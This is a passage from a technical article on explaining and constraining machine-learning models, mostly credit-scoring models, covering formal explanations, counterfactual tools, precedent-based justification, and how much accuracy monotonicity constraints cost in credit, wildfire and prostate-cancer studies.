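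A dishonest seller can also exploit impossible cases. The seller can build a model that recognises made-up cases and behaves well only on those, so that an explanation based on them looks harmless. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* cites work by Slack and others (2020) on attacks of this kind.

The paper itself concerns formal explanations, which come with a proof. A "why" explanation is a minimal set of inputs X that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are. With background knowledge φ, the guarantee has to hold only for possible cases:

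for every case x that obeys φ and matches the applicant on X, the prediction is the same.

A "why not" explanation is a minimal set of inputs that, if changed, could alter the prediction. When background knowledge φ is used, the altered case must also satisfy φ.

For example, a model might approve applicants who have a job, work some hours and have no late payments, and refuse everyone else. Without background knowledge, explaining an approval takes all three facts. Given the background knowledge that people have a job exactly when they work some hours, the explanation can leave out either of those two facts. The same knowledge makes the "why not" explanation longer, because the job and the hours have to change together. Without it, changing only the job entry would be enough for a refusal, but the result would be an unemployed person who works.

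The paper proves that every "why" explanation contains one that is valid given the knowledge, and that every "why not" explanation that respects the knowledge contains one that ignores it. For boosted trees on the census data, the shortest "why" explanations fell from an average of 5.0 inputs to 2.8 when the knowledge was used, and the shortest "why not" explanations grew from 1.1 to 2.1.

The researchers then used the same knowledge to judge explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a method that looks for a rule under which the prediction rarely changes. They counted an explanation as correct if it met the formal definition. For boosted trees, using this knowledge raised the share of correct explanations from 38% to 61% for LIME, from 73% to 94% for SHAP and from 14% to 73% for Anchor. The explanations were the same, but many of the counterexamples against them had described impossible people,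 and the new test excluded these.

These results depend on the background knowledge being true. The researchers used a program, rather than experts, to extract every short rule that had no exceptions in the training data. On average, the rules were over 99% accurate on new cases, but a rule may have no exceptions only because the data are sparse. If no past borrower had both three late payments and heavy debt, the program could extract a rule that no borrower ever will. The explanations would then ignore that combination, even though the model had no data on it and is most likely to be wrong there. The method can list the rules behind each explanation so that a person can reject a bad rule.

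Formal explanations also require the whole model in a form that a logic solver can use. A lender could provide this for a frozen model of its own, but not for one that it can only query.

### Setting conditions on the answer

State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, avoid this problem by reasoning about a stand-in. Their program of that name works with a decision tree. If the lender's model is a black box, the lender first trains a tree to imitate it. Each path through the tree becomes a list of linear inequalities, and the user adds others. In the notation of the program, F is the applicant's file and CE is a file that would get the other decision. The user might require

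CE.age ≥ F.age and CE.birthplace = F.birthplace,

so that no advice tells an applicant to become younger or to have been born elsewhere. A solver then finds all the files that satisfy every inequality, or the closest one on each path. The applicant's file can be incomplete, with a range in place of a value. If no file qualifies, the program returns no answer, which means that no permitted change would reverse the tree's decision.

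The method depends on how well the tree imitates the black box. On five datasets, four of them about credit, trees with three levels of questions matched the black box's output in 77% to 98% of cases. For many answers, the program can also check the region it proposes by drawing 10,000 random files from it and running the black box on each. This test is useful, but the files are spread evenly over the region and may not resemble real applicants.

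State and colleagues compared REASONX with DiCE, a common tool for finding counterfactuals, on the census data. With no extra conditions, REASONX proposed much smaller changes, with an average distance of 0.065 on a standardised scale, against 0.82 to 1.04 for DiCE. It found an answer for 96% of people, while DiCE always found one. The distances are not quite comparable because REASONX measures to the tree's boundary, and a file just across that boundary may still be on the wrong side of the black box's. The researchers have not yet tested the program with users.

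They also show that retraining a model can make its earlier advice wrong. They trained one tree on each half of the census data to simulate retraining on newer records. For one person, the first tree required a capital gain above $5,095.50 to predict a high income, and the second required more than $5,119. If that person followed the first tree's advice and reported $5,100, the second tree would not predict a high income. The same could happen to an applicant if the seller updates the lender's model.

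### Arguing from precedents

*Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) explains a prediction the way a lawyer defends a ruling. One side cites an earlier case with the same outcome, and the other points out ways the new case is weaker. The first side can reply that other differences make up for the weakness, and domain knowledge determines which replies are acceptable.

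One example is a model that predicts whether an attack was terrorism. The new attack killed or injured ten people and involved a sophisticated weapon, while the precedent had five casualties and a simple weapon. More casualties make terrorism more likely, but in this example a sophisticated weapon makes it less likely. An expert might supply the rule that casualties outweigh the weapon if there are at least four. Other experts can add exceptions, such as an extremely sophisticated weapon, and exceptions to those exceptions, and the user sees the whole exchange.

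Experts may not have such rules ready, so Peters and colleagues also derive them from data. They group past cases with a program that learns simple rules, then compute the black box's SHAP scores within each group. If one set of inputs matters more than another by a chosen margin, they count the first as outweighing the second. They tried this on a database of terrorist incidents with a model that predicts suicide attacks. The method produced 56 groups, with up to 115,192 possible relations between sets of inputs, too many for any expert to review. They judge success by the number of relations and the number of inputs in each, which doesn't test whether an expert would agree with the relations.

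This step is also circular, because the importance scores come from the black box whose predictions the argument is supposed to justify. If the lender's model relied heavily on the branch, the method might derive the rule that the branch outweighs late payments, then use that rule to justify the model's predictions. An expert would have to notice the rule and remove it.

The larger problem is that the method can justify any prediction. When no strength makes up for a weakness, its rules allow an empty reply, one that cites nothing, which Peters and colleagues call a somewhat unsatisfactory but necessary default. Suppose the black box approves Ines, and the closest precedent is a borrower with the same debt and two late payments who repaid. The other side objects that Ines has three late payments. Nothing else in her file is better than the precedent's, so the defence gives the empty reply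 and wins. A lender using this method should treat every empty reply as a reason to check the model's decision.

### When the explanation hides a fault

These explanation methods do not change the model's predictions, so its accuracy and violations stay the same. Constraining an explanation can make it better or worse, depending mainly on what the constraint describes.

Some constraints describe people, such as the rule that someone without a job works zero hours. The lender never sees cases that break such a rule, so the explanation can leave them out without losing anything. This makes it shorter or more accurate, as in the LIME example.

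Other constraints describe what an applicant can or should do, such as the earlier filter on Omar's advice or a REASONX query that rules out any increase in late payments. These constraints help the applicant but can hide a fault from the lender.

Constraints that describe how the model should behave are the most dangerous. In the argument from precedents, more late payments always count against an applicant, whether or not the black box treats them that way. A loan officer who reads only such arguments will believe that the model follows this rule.

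The same tools can find faults if the lender reverses the condition. It could query REASONX for two applicants with equal debt, where the one with more late payments is approved and the other is refused. If the tree has learned the black box's fault, the solver will return a pair like Omar and Ines, and two queries to the black box will confirm the fault. If the solver finds no such pair, the tree doesn't have the fault, but the black box still may.

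For individual decisions, the lender can produce each explanation with and without the constraints and look at the cases the constraints removed. A removed case that no real person could match was irrelevant. If a real applicant could submit it, as Ines did, the lender has found a fault in the model and needs a rule in front of the model to correct it.

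## Measuring how much accuracy is given up

A lender that can retrain its model, or put rules in front of it, will want to know how much the change reduces accuracy. Most losses are too small to distinguish from noise in an ordinary test, so the comparison needs some care.

### A fair comparison

1. Before training anything, write down the largest acceptable loss and the measure that will decide it.
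2. Train one model with the constraint and one without it on the same cases, and tune both equally.
3. Score both models on the same test cases, which must play no part in training, tuning or the choice of constraints.
4. Resample the test cases in pairs to get an interval for the loss.
5. Report how well each model ranks applicants separately from how accurate its probabilities are.

The first step matters because people who have already seen a 1.5% loss can usually find a reason to accept it or another measure on which it looks smaller.

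Tuning means choosing settings such as the depth and number of trees. In the credit benchmark mentioned earlier, Koklev tried the same 625 combinations of settings for each model, or 256 on the largest dataset. He picked the best combination by training on two thirds of the training data and checking on the remaining third, three times over. Each model needs its own search because a constrained model has fewer ways to fit noise, so it may do best with deeper trees. If a lender reused the unconstrained model's settings, it would wrongly attribute any accuracy lost through poor tuning to the constraint.

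The lender resamples the 10,000 test cases by drawing one at random 10,000 times, putting each case back before drawing the next, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the AUC of both models on this draw and records the percentage loss. After 1,000 draws, it discards the 25 lowest and 25 highest losses, and the rest span a 95% interval. Using the same draw for both models removes most of the noise, because a draw with many hard cases lowers both AUCs.

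### From AUC to wrong decisions

Suppose the lender tests both models on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 1,000 defaulted. The unconstrained model has an AUC of 0.800 and the constrained one 0.792. The relative loss is

(0.800 − 0.792) / 0.800 = 1.0%.

This slightly understates the loss, since random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. As a share of the advantage over guessing, the loss is 0.008 / 0.300, or 2.7%.

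With 1,000 defaulters, chance can shift each AUC by about 0.016 in either direction, which is twice the gap between the two models. If the lender had tested each model on different borrowers, it could not have told which was more accurate. Suppose that resampling in pairs gives an interval of 0.4% to 1.6% for the loss in accuracy. A lender that had set its limit at 2% can accept the constraint, but one that had set it at 1% needs more test cases to decide. An interval from −1% to 3% would include zero, but the loss could still be as large as 3%.

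A loan officer will find it easier to judge the loss in accuracy as a number of wrong decisions. If the lender approves the safest 80% of applicants, it can count the mistakes on the test cases. The table shows typical counts for these two AUCs. It assumes that the scores of defaulters and of other borrowers follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, centred 1.19 standard deviations apart for the first model and 1.15 for the second.

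| | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters approved | 425 | 438 |
| Good borrowers refused | 1,425 | 1,438 |
| All wrong decisions | 1,850 | 1,876 |

The constraint leads to 26 more wrong decisions. The two kinds of mistake rise by the same number because the lender refuses 2,000 people either way, so each extra defaulter it approves takes the place of someone who would have repaid. The lender should still count the mistakes at its own cut-off, because AUC covers every possible cut-off and two models with the same AUC can perform differently at the one the lender uses.

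AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions. If a model halved everyone's predicted risk, its AUC would stay the same, but a lender that sets interest rates from those risks would charge too little. The Brier score would reveal the problem. Koklev uses it to measure calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual default rates, but it also reflects how well the model separates safe borrowers from risky ones. A model that predicts a 10% risk for everyone when 10% default is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones. A worse Brier score therefore doesn't prove that the probabilities have become biased. The lender can check for bias by grouping borrowers by predicted risk and comparing each group's average prediction with its default rate.

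### Why a constraint can cost nothing, or help

Dziugaite and colleagues divide a trained model's error into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted set. The estimation error is whatever training adds because it has only a limited sample and may pick a different model from that set. So the effect of a constraint is

change in error = rise in approximation error − fall in estimation error.

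For the reasons given earlier, the first term is never negative and the second is usually positive. The second can be larger than the first.

For example, among the invented lender's heavy-debt borrowers with two or three late payments, four in five have two and one in five has three. Suppose their true default rates are 30% and 20%, so the lender's condition is false for these people. For simplicity, suppose also that the constraint gives both groups the same prediction. The best shared prediction is 28%, which adds 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.08² = 0.0016 to the Brier score, however much data the lender has. But the lender has to estimate the rates from n past borrowers, and errors in those estimates add, on average, 0.37/n with separate predictions and 0.20/n with a shared one. The table gives the total excess over the best possible Brier score.

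| Past borrowers (n) | Separate predictions | Shared prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0074 | 0.0056 |
| 106 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 0.0020 |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |

The constraint improves accuracy with 50 borrowers, even though it is false, but reduces it with 5,000, where almost all of the loss is approximation error. If the two true rates were equal, the shared prediction would be better at every sample size, though only negligibly with 5,000 borrowers. A monotonicity constraint merges the groups only when they are in the wrong order in the records, so it helps less in small samples and starts to reduce accuracy at a smaller sample size, about 75 borrowers.

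For models in general, Dziugaite and colleagues show that the estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error among the permitted models. With high probability, this gap is no larger than roughly √(capacity / number of cases), where capacity measures how many different patterns the models can fit. When the cases far outnumber the capacity, neither the constrained nor the unconstrained set of models has much estimation error, so the constraint reduces accuracy only by the rise in approximation error. When data are scarcer, the constraint can reduce accuracy, leave it unchanged or improve it.

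If the larger set contains an almost perfect model, however, the set's estimation error can fall in proportion to capacity divided by the number of cases, without the square root. Ignoring constants, a capacity of 100 and 10,000 cases then give an error of 0.01 instead of 0.1. A constrained set with a quarter of the capacity but no near-perfect model still has an estimation error of √(25 / 10,000) = 0.05, so both its best model and its estimation error may be worse.

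A constraint can also make the best model harder to find. Consider rules of the form "refuse if A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no fast program can always find a good rule of this form. The same rule becomes easy to learn if the program is allowed to write it as a long list of three-part clauses, though this takes more data and the result is harder to read. So part of the measured loss in accuracy can come from the search missing a good constrained model.

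The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues assumes that nobody used the training data to choose the constraint. Koklev checked the direction of each constraint on the training data, as the hypothetical lender did. His test results are still fair, but the analysis no longer guarantees less overfitting.

### The most a constraint can cost

Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, gives a simple upper limit on the loss. A model that ignores late payments never lowers the risk when they increase, so it satisfies the lender's constraint. It would satisfy the opposite constraint too. Since every model that ignores the constrained inputs is permitted, the best permitted model is at least as good as the best of those. Hence

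0 ≤ price of the constraint ≤ loss from dropping the constrained inputs.

This holds for any measure of accuracy. It also holds for soft constraints, however strong the penalty, as long as the penalty is zero for a model that ignores the inputs.

The lender can use this limit to interpret its 0.008 loss. If a model trained without late payments has an AUC of 0.760, the constraint could have lowered AUC by up to 0.040, and it lowered it by a fifth of that. If the AUC without late payments is instead 0.797, perhaps because other inputs carry nearly the same information, no constraint on late payments could lower AUC by more than 0.003, even one in the wrong direction. A small loss would then be no evidence that the lender had chosen the right direction. A measured loss of 0.008 would be a sign of noise or faulty training, because the limit applies to the best model of each kind, and a program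 may not return the best one.

Kriuk recommends first comparing two ordinary models, one with the inputs in question and one without them. If the difference in their accuracy is smaller than the noise in the test, there is no point in measuring how much accuracy the constraint gives up.

### Five credit datasets

Koklev used five public datasets to measure how much accuracy the three tree programs described earlier, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, lose under monotonicity constraints. He used 1,000 paired resamples for each comparison. For four of the datasets, he tested on a random 30% of cases. For the fifth, from the online lender Lending Club, he trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018. The losses in the table are averages over the three programs.

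| Dataset | Training cases | Default rate | Inputs constrained | AUC loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 30.0% | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish bankruptcy | 7,352 | 4.7% | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 22.1% | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6.7% | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 20.0% | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

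The AUC loss depended less on the program than on the dataset. It averaged 0.6% with CatBoost and 0.9% with each of the other two. In 10 of the 15 comparisons the interval for the loss excluded zero, but that doesn't show whether the losses are large enough to matter. For XGBoost on Lending Club, the interval runs from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the loss is almost certainly real but too small to worry about. On German Credit, which has only 300 test cases, it runs from −1.0% to 3.2%, so the constraint might have raised AUC there or lowered it by more than it did in the Polish data.

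In the Polish results, the AUC fell by only 2.4%, but the area under the precision–recall curve fell by 14% to 16%. That curve shows how the share of flagged companies that really go bankrupt changes as the bank flags more companies. Its area fell much more than the AUC because bankruptcy is rare. The test set has about 150 failing companies and 3,000 healthy ones. If 60 of the healthy companies moved from the bottom of the risk ranking to the top, the AUC would fall by only about 0.02, but the first 60 companies the bank flagged would all be healthy.

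The 12.9% rise in the Brier score may be small in absolute terms. Predicting a 4.7% risk for every company would give a score of 0.045, so unless the unconstrained models did worse than that, the rise was less than 0.006. A lender predicting a rare outcome should look at both the relative and the absolute change.

Koklev concludes that constraints reduce accuracy least on large datasets and most when they cover many inputs in a dataset of moderate size. The figures fit this conclusion, but five datasets are too few to separate the possible causes. The share of constrained inputs doesn't explain the losses by itself, since it is 64% in the Polish data and 60% in Give Me Some Credit, where the loss was a tenth as large. Koklev suggests that the number of constrained inputs relative to the number of cases may matter more. That ratio is about the same for German Credit (4 per 700 training cases)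 and the Polish data (41 per 7,352), but the average losses were 0.3% and 2.4%. The German Credit result therefore doesn't support the suggestion, though the dataset is too small to be conclusive.

In theory, more data doesn't reduce the accuracy lost to a false constraint. In the table of shared and separate predictions, the constraint began to reduce accuracy only once there were enough borrowers to estimate the true rates well. A loss of 0.1% with over 800,000 training cases therefore suggests that the three Lending Club constraints are close to true, or that other inputs can make up for them. A lender with just as much data and a mistaken constraint could lose far more accuracy.

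There are other reasons not to treat 0.1% to 2.4% as the normal range. The benchmark is the work of one independent researcher and covers only public datasets, boosted trees and a single kind of constraint. Each dataset was also split only once. Resampling the test cases shows how much the result depends on which cases were in the test set, but not how the models would have differed with other training cases.

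Some of the constraints are questionable too. In the Taiwanese data, Koklev requires the risk to rise with the numerical codes for education and marital status, although he says that constraints should apply only to numeric inputs because categories have no natural order. He also requires the risk to rise with the credit limit, but the correct direction can depend on whether the model includes income. Better constraints might avoid part of the 1.1% loss.

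### Constraints in the wrong direction

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, a higher income could never lower the risk. The average AUC loss rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the average Brier loss from 3.0% to 11.0%.

| Dataset | AUC loss, correct direction | AUC loss, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
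| Taiwan credit cards | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcy | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| German Credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |

A 21.2% loss would take a model from an AUC of 0.85 to 0.67. Under Kriuk's limit, reversing a constraint can't hurt the model more than dropping the inputs would, so the constrained inputs in Give Me Some Credit must account for roughly a fifth or more of the model's AUC. With the correct constraints, the loss was 0.2%, so the model kept nearly all of that information.

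The Polish figures are less reassuring, since the reversed constraints lose only about 1.6 times as much accuracy as the supposedly correct ones. Koklev advises reconsidering a set of constraints when it loses nearly as much accuracy as the reversed set. Perhaps the 23 unconstrained financial ratios carry much of the same information as the 41 constrained ones, which would limit the loss under either set of constraints. Some of the 41 directions may also be wrong. A company's ratio of assets to debts can be high because it is healthy or because nobody will lend to it, and the constraint allows only for the first.

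Koklev takes the large average gap as evidence that his directions are right. The gap supports them as a group, but because he reversed them all at once, one wrong direction among several right ones would hardly affect it. A lender could test each constraint by reversing it alone. If the AUC barely changes, or improves, the experts should reconsider the direction for that input.

### A large loss outside credit

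Kriuk found much larger losses in the wildfire study that tests the limit. The task was to classify 26,681 fires into three severity levels. The constraints covered four weather inputs and came from textbook physics, such as the rule that higher temperatures never make a fire less severe. Kriuk measured accuracy by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three levels. Each F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions of that level that are correct with the share of fires at that level that it identifies. A perfect model scores 1.

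The constraints lowered the model's score by 0.047 when its inputs included each fire's coordinates, and by 0.347 when they did not. Location is a good substitute for weather, so a model with the coordinates could satisfy the constraints on weather and lose little accuracy. A model given only the coordinates reached 93% of the full model's score on fires in unfamiliar areas.

The constraints caused 37% of the largest accuracy loss they could have caused when the model had coordinates, and 82% when it didn't. A figure close to 100% means that the model would have done almost as well by ignoring the weather, and Kriuk regards this as evidence against the physical rule. The rule may still be true when everything else is equal. For instance, hot regions may have sparser vegetation than cool ones, and the model can't tell the regions apart without coordinates. The effect of a larger credit limit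 was obscured in the same way when the lender dropped income from its model.

The result also depended on how Kriuk chose the test set. Nearby fires are alike, so a random test set makes prediction too easy. The unconstrained model scored 0.83 on a random test set but only 0.60 when Kriuk held out whole squares of the map, two degrees on a side. The constraints lowered the score by 0.046 with one-degree squares but seemed to raise it by 0.014 with ten-degree squares.

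That improvement is probably noise. In theory, a model with more freedom can't have a worse optimum than one with less. Kriuk checked this order in 318 comparisons between models, and the largest reversal was 0.022. He therefore treats any loss of accuracy smaller than that as unmeasurable, including 4 of the 21 in his main results. A lender could estimate its own noise in the same way by comparing constrained models with models that lack the constrained inputs.

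A model can often break a rule in ways that hardly affect its accuracy, so the number of violations can be a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by enforcing the rule. When Kriuk changed a weather input slightly and the unconstrained model's prediction moved noticeably, it moved in the wrong direction about 48% of the time. Yet enforcing the rule reduced accuracy by only 0.047 when coordinates were available. This is a single-author study of one dataset, but it shows that the small accuracy losses seen in credit don't carry over to every field.

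### Choosing what to compare with

These measurements all compare a constrained model with an unconstrained one. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* argues that in credit this is often the wrong comparison. Many lenders already summarise each borrower's history in a few figures, such as the average balance over the past year or the number of missed payments, and feed these into boosted trees with monotonicity constraints. As explained earlier, such a system can be monotone all the way from the raw records to the score. A lender considering replacing it with a monotone neural network would have the guarantee either way, so it should compare the two monotone models directly.

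The paper does this on synthetic records, where the true pattern of risk is known. The network's main advantage is that it learns how quickly old events stop mattering, whereas an analyst has to choose the time spans of the summaries in advance. When the analyst's choices didn't match the true rate, the existing kind of system lost up to 0.019 in AUC, but the strongest set of hand-made summaries stayed within 0.004 of the network. A lender that measured only the gap between constrained and unconstrained models would not learn either figure.

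### The price of interpretability

A model is either monotonic or not, so the accuracy given up for monotonicity is a single number. Because readability comes in degrees, *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) describes the tradeoff with a curve that gives the lowest error available at each level of readability. The plots of accuracy against rule coverage for hybrid models are similar curves.

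To put a number on readability, they imagine someone explaining a model one step at a time. For a linear model, a step changes one coefficient. For a decision tree, it adds one split. After each step the listener has a simpler model in mind, and the explanation is easier to follow if these intermediate models already make sense. If c(m_k) is the error of the model after step k, the difficulty of an explanation with K steps is

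γc(m₁) + γ²c(m₂) + … + γᴷc(m_K),

and the difficulty of a model is that of its easiest explanation. A large γ favours models with few steps. A small γ favours explanations that are accurate from the start, even if they take longer.

In one example, a linear model predicts a child's age from height and weight, which are closely correlated. The best model is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, in standardised units, and its error is 0.25. Explaining the height coefficient first gives an intermediate model with an error of 1.13. Starting with weight gives one with an error of 4.74, because it implies that heavier children are younger. With γ at 1, the two explanations have difficulties of 1.38 and 4.99. A third explanation makes each step as accurate as possible before moving on, with errors of 0.42 and then 0.39. Its difficulty is only 0.81, but its final model's error is 0.14 higher than the best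 model's.

Bertsimas and colleagues also tried the method on average test scores in Californian schools. They started from a model that used only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches and had an error of 0.122. Four steps reduced this to 0.097:

1. Add the average income of the district (0.122).
2. Reduce the weight on subsidised lunches, which had partly stood in for income (0.117).
3. Add the share of pupils who are learning English (0.099).
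4. Add spending per pupil (0.097).

The best linear model with all ten inputs has an error of 0.095, so the readable version's error is 0.002 higher, or about 2%. The first step brings no improvement on its own, so a method that required improvement at every step would have skipped it and ended up with a worse model.

The formula assumes that people take in a model one coefficient at a time and are bothered by inaccurate intermediate steps, but the researchers didn't test these assumptions on readers. They also calculate the error on the data they used to fit the models. A restriction can never reduce the error on that data below the unrestricted optimum, so their curve can't show when a simpler model predicts new outcomes better.

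## Finding out what the constrained model teaches

People read a model's curves to learn about the world as well as to check the model. With a constrained model, they can easily overestimate what they have learned. The lender's constrained model never predicts a lower risk after an extra late payment, but a loan officer who sees this on a chart has learned nothing about late payments, because the lender built that rule into the model. People can learn something new only from what the experts left unconstrained, or from signs that the data didn't fit the constraints.

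### Nine constraints on survival after prostate cancer

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, studied US registry records of 85,432 men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The team, mostly at Stanford University, used 23 inputs to predict whether a man would be alive ten years after treatment. Of the men studied, 74.9% were.

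Five clinicians answered a survey about how an increase in each input would affect survival if the others stayed the same. The researchers kept the inputs on which most of them agreed, then discussed these with a clinician on the team. They ended up with nine inputs for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival. These were age, other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, two Gleason grades (which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look), and the level of PSA, a protein in the blood.

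Vallon and colleagues trained boosted trees on 68,345 of the men, once with the constraints and once without, and tested both models on the other 17,087. Both had an AUC of 0.77, but their partial dependence plots differed. In the unconstrained model, predicted survival went up and down as the tumour's stage, the PSA level or the second Gleason grade increased, while in the constrained model it only fell or stayed level. Some of the irregularities occurred where the training data were plentiful. In another example from the study, a neural network and a boosted-tree model trained on the same data both gave irregular curves for stage, but with different shapes.

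The researchers then repeated the comparison with 18 smaller training set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 men, drawing 300 random samples of each size. The constrained model was more accurate when trained on 100 or 200 men. With more men, the two models were about equally accurate.

But the two models' predictions never became the same. Vallon and colleagues measured the average gap between the models' predicted chances of survival, the difference between their SHAP attributions, and how often they disagreed about which of two men was more likely to survive. All three fell as the training set grew, then levelled off above zero.

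In an appendix, they reversed all nine constraints, so that greater age or a later stage could never lower predicted survival. The reversed model was significantly less accurate than the unconstrained one at every training set size.

### Why the constrained curve confirms nothing

Vallon and colleagues suggest underspecification as one reason for these results, since many models that behave differently can fit the data equally well. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so for two models A and B,

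AUC of A − AUC of B = (share of pairs only A orders correctly) − (share only B orders correctly).

If the models disagree on 4% of pairs, and each ranks half of those correctly, their AUCs are identical, so the test gives no reason to prefer either model's curves.

A clinician may still find the constrained curves more convincing because they match clinical experience. But the match is circular. Let B be the belief that a higher PSA never improves survival, and let D be the observation that the constrained model's curve for PSA never rises. The program guarantees D, so

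P(D | B) = P(D | not B) = 1, and therefore P(B | D) = P(B).

Seeing the constrained curve should not change the clinician's confidence in the belief. Anyone who becomes more confident has counted the survey answers twice, once as an opinion and once as a finding. If the unconstrained curve had fallen steadily, that would have been some evidence for the belief, because nothing forced it to fall.

The accuracy figures are also evidence, though weaker than they look. Accuracy falls when the constraints are reversed, which shows that the clinicians' nine directions, taken together, fit the data better than the opposite nine. As in the credit benchmark, reversing them all at once can't show that each direction is right. The two AUCs of 0.77 come from one training run, and rounding to two decimal places could hide a loss of almost 0.01. The advantage with 100 or 200 patients isn't proof either,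 since even a false constraint can help in a small sample. Koklev is suitably careful about his credit results, calling them consistent with constraints that match the process behind the data.

### A belief that fails for some patients

The constraint on PSA shows that equal accuracy can hide differences between models. The clinicians are right about PSA on average. *Age and Prostate-Specific Antigen Level Prior to Diagnosis Predict Risk of Death* covers 230,081 US veterans with prostate cancer, and in every age group those with higher PSA before diagnosis were more likely to die of the disease.

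The pattern reverses among men with high-grade cancer, whose cancer cells are very abnormal. A cancer is high-grade if its two Gleason grades add up to a score of 8 to 10. Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of survival in patients with low vs. intermediate prostate-specific antigen concentrations*, analysed registry records of 233,554 US men whose PSA was no higher than 10 nanograms per millilitre. Among those with high-grade cancer, men with a PSA of 4 or less died at a rate 17% higher than men with a PSA between 4 and 10 (95% interval 7% to 28%), after adjustment for age, race, stage and treatment. Among men with a lower Gleason score and the earliest-stage tumours, those with a low PSA died at a rate 9% lower.

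*Clinical feature and gene expression analysis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 365,558 men from the same national registry programme. Men with high-grade cancer and a PSA of 2.5 or less had the highest rate of death from prostate cancer. The rate was a third lower in men with high-grade cancer and a higher PSA. The two studies overlap, so they aren't independent evidence, but Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier cohorts, of about 495,000 and 102,000 men, with the same pattern. The reason is still uncertain. One suggestion is that some tumours are so abnormal that they no longer produce much PSA.

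A model with the clinicians' constraint can't reproduce this pattern. At best, it can predict the same survival for a high-grade patient whether his PSA is 2 or 8.

The AUC would hardly change, because so few patients are affected. Only 0.5% of the men studied by Zhang and colleagues had high-grade cancer and a PSA of 2.5 or less. The same share of Vallon and colleagues' test set would be about 80 men. Suppose that 40 of them were among the roughly 4,300 who died, and that the constraint makes each of the 40 look safer than a tenth of the survivors, when he should look less safe than all of those. The AUC then falls by

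(40 / 4,300) × 0.1 ≈ 0.001.

A doctor advising one of these men could underestimate his danger, and nobody would notice from the overall score.

The unconstrained model isn't necessarily right about these men either. Its irregular curves may be mostly noise, and a plot that averages over all patients would barely show a pattern confined to 80 of them. To find out, the researchers would have to compare the two models on high-grade patients alone. Vallon and colleagues list such tests for distinguishing models with the same overall accuracy. A developer can compare the models within subgroups, on a different population, or on cases where one input has been deliberately changed.

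### Whether clinicians can recognise the constrained model

Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could pick out the constrained model from its explanations. Six clinicians each judged 36 patients, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw two bar charts, one per model, of the SHAP attributions for the five inputs that mattered most. They then chose the chart they thought had the better prediction, without knowing how the models differed. The researchers trained each model on 400 men and used pairs whose attributions were especially far apart.

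The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), about the rate expected by chance. Their confidence averaged 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, whichever model they chose. They were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two sets of attributions differed more, with each extra unit of difference multiplying the odds by about 1.34 (p = 0.031).

Vallon and colleagues treat this trend as first evidence that clinicians can tell the models apart when the differences are large enough, but the evidence is thin. If clinicians preferred the constrained model more often as the differences grew, yet less than half the time overall, they must have preferred it less than half the time when the differences were small. Only one clinician saw each patient, so the study can't show whether two clinicians would have agreed.

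The charts also left out the comparison the clinicians needed. A chart for one patient can't show a violation of monotonicity, just as Ines's file looked fine on its own. A better test would show clinicians two patients who differ only in PSA or stage, with both models' predictions for each.

### Where new knowledge can still come from

Fourteen of the 23 inputs in the prostate study had no constraint, so the experts didn't determine the shapes of their curves. But a constraint on one input can distort the curve for another. If the model can't use PSA in the way that best fits the data, a related input may take over part of PSA's role. It is therefore worth comparing the curves for unconstrained inputs in both models, because a shape that appears only in the constrained model may be a side effect of the constraint.

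The model also learns the size of an effect from the data, because a monotonicity constraint fixes only its direction. *Prognosis of Gleason score 8 prostatic adenocarcinoma in needle biopsies* provides an example. A score of 8 can be 3 + 5, 4 + 4 or 5 + 3, where the first number is the grade of the most common cell pattern. Among 18,281 men with this score, the share who died of prostate cancer within five years was 10% for 3 + 5, 22% for 4 + 4 and 32% for 5 + 3. Under the clinicians' constraints, predicted survival cannot rise when one grade rises and the other stays fixed. Between these three groups one grade rises while the other falls, so a constrained model could rank them in any order, and if it predicts the worst survival for 5 + 3, it learned that from the data.

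Flat stretches in a constrained curve are also worth checking. When the data slope the wrong way, the closest permitted curve is usually level, as in the lender's 28% for both two and three late payments. A flat stretch could therefore mean either that the input has no effect there or that the constraint is stopping the curve from following the data, and the unconstrained model can show which.

A monotone model can still learn interactions, such as a third court judgment mattering a great deal for one group and hardly at all for another. But it can't learn that an effect changes direction between groups, as the effect of PSA does between low-grade and high-grade cancer. To capture that, the modeler has to loosen the constraint, perhaps by applying it only to low-grade patients or only above a certain level of PSA. Koklev suggests further research on constraints that apply to only part of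 an input's range.

### A high price as evidence against a belief

A small loss of accuracy is weak support for a constraint, but a large loss is a warning that either the belief behind the constraint is wrong for these people or the data are wrong.

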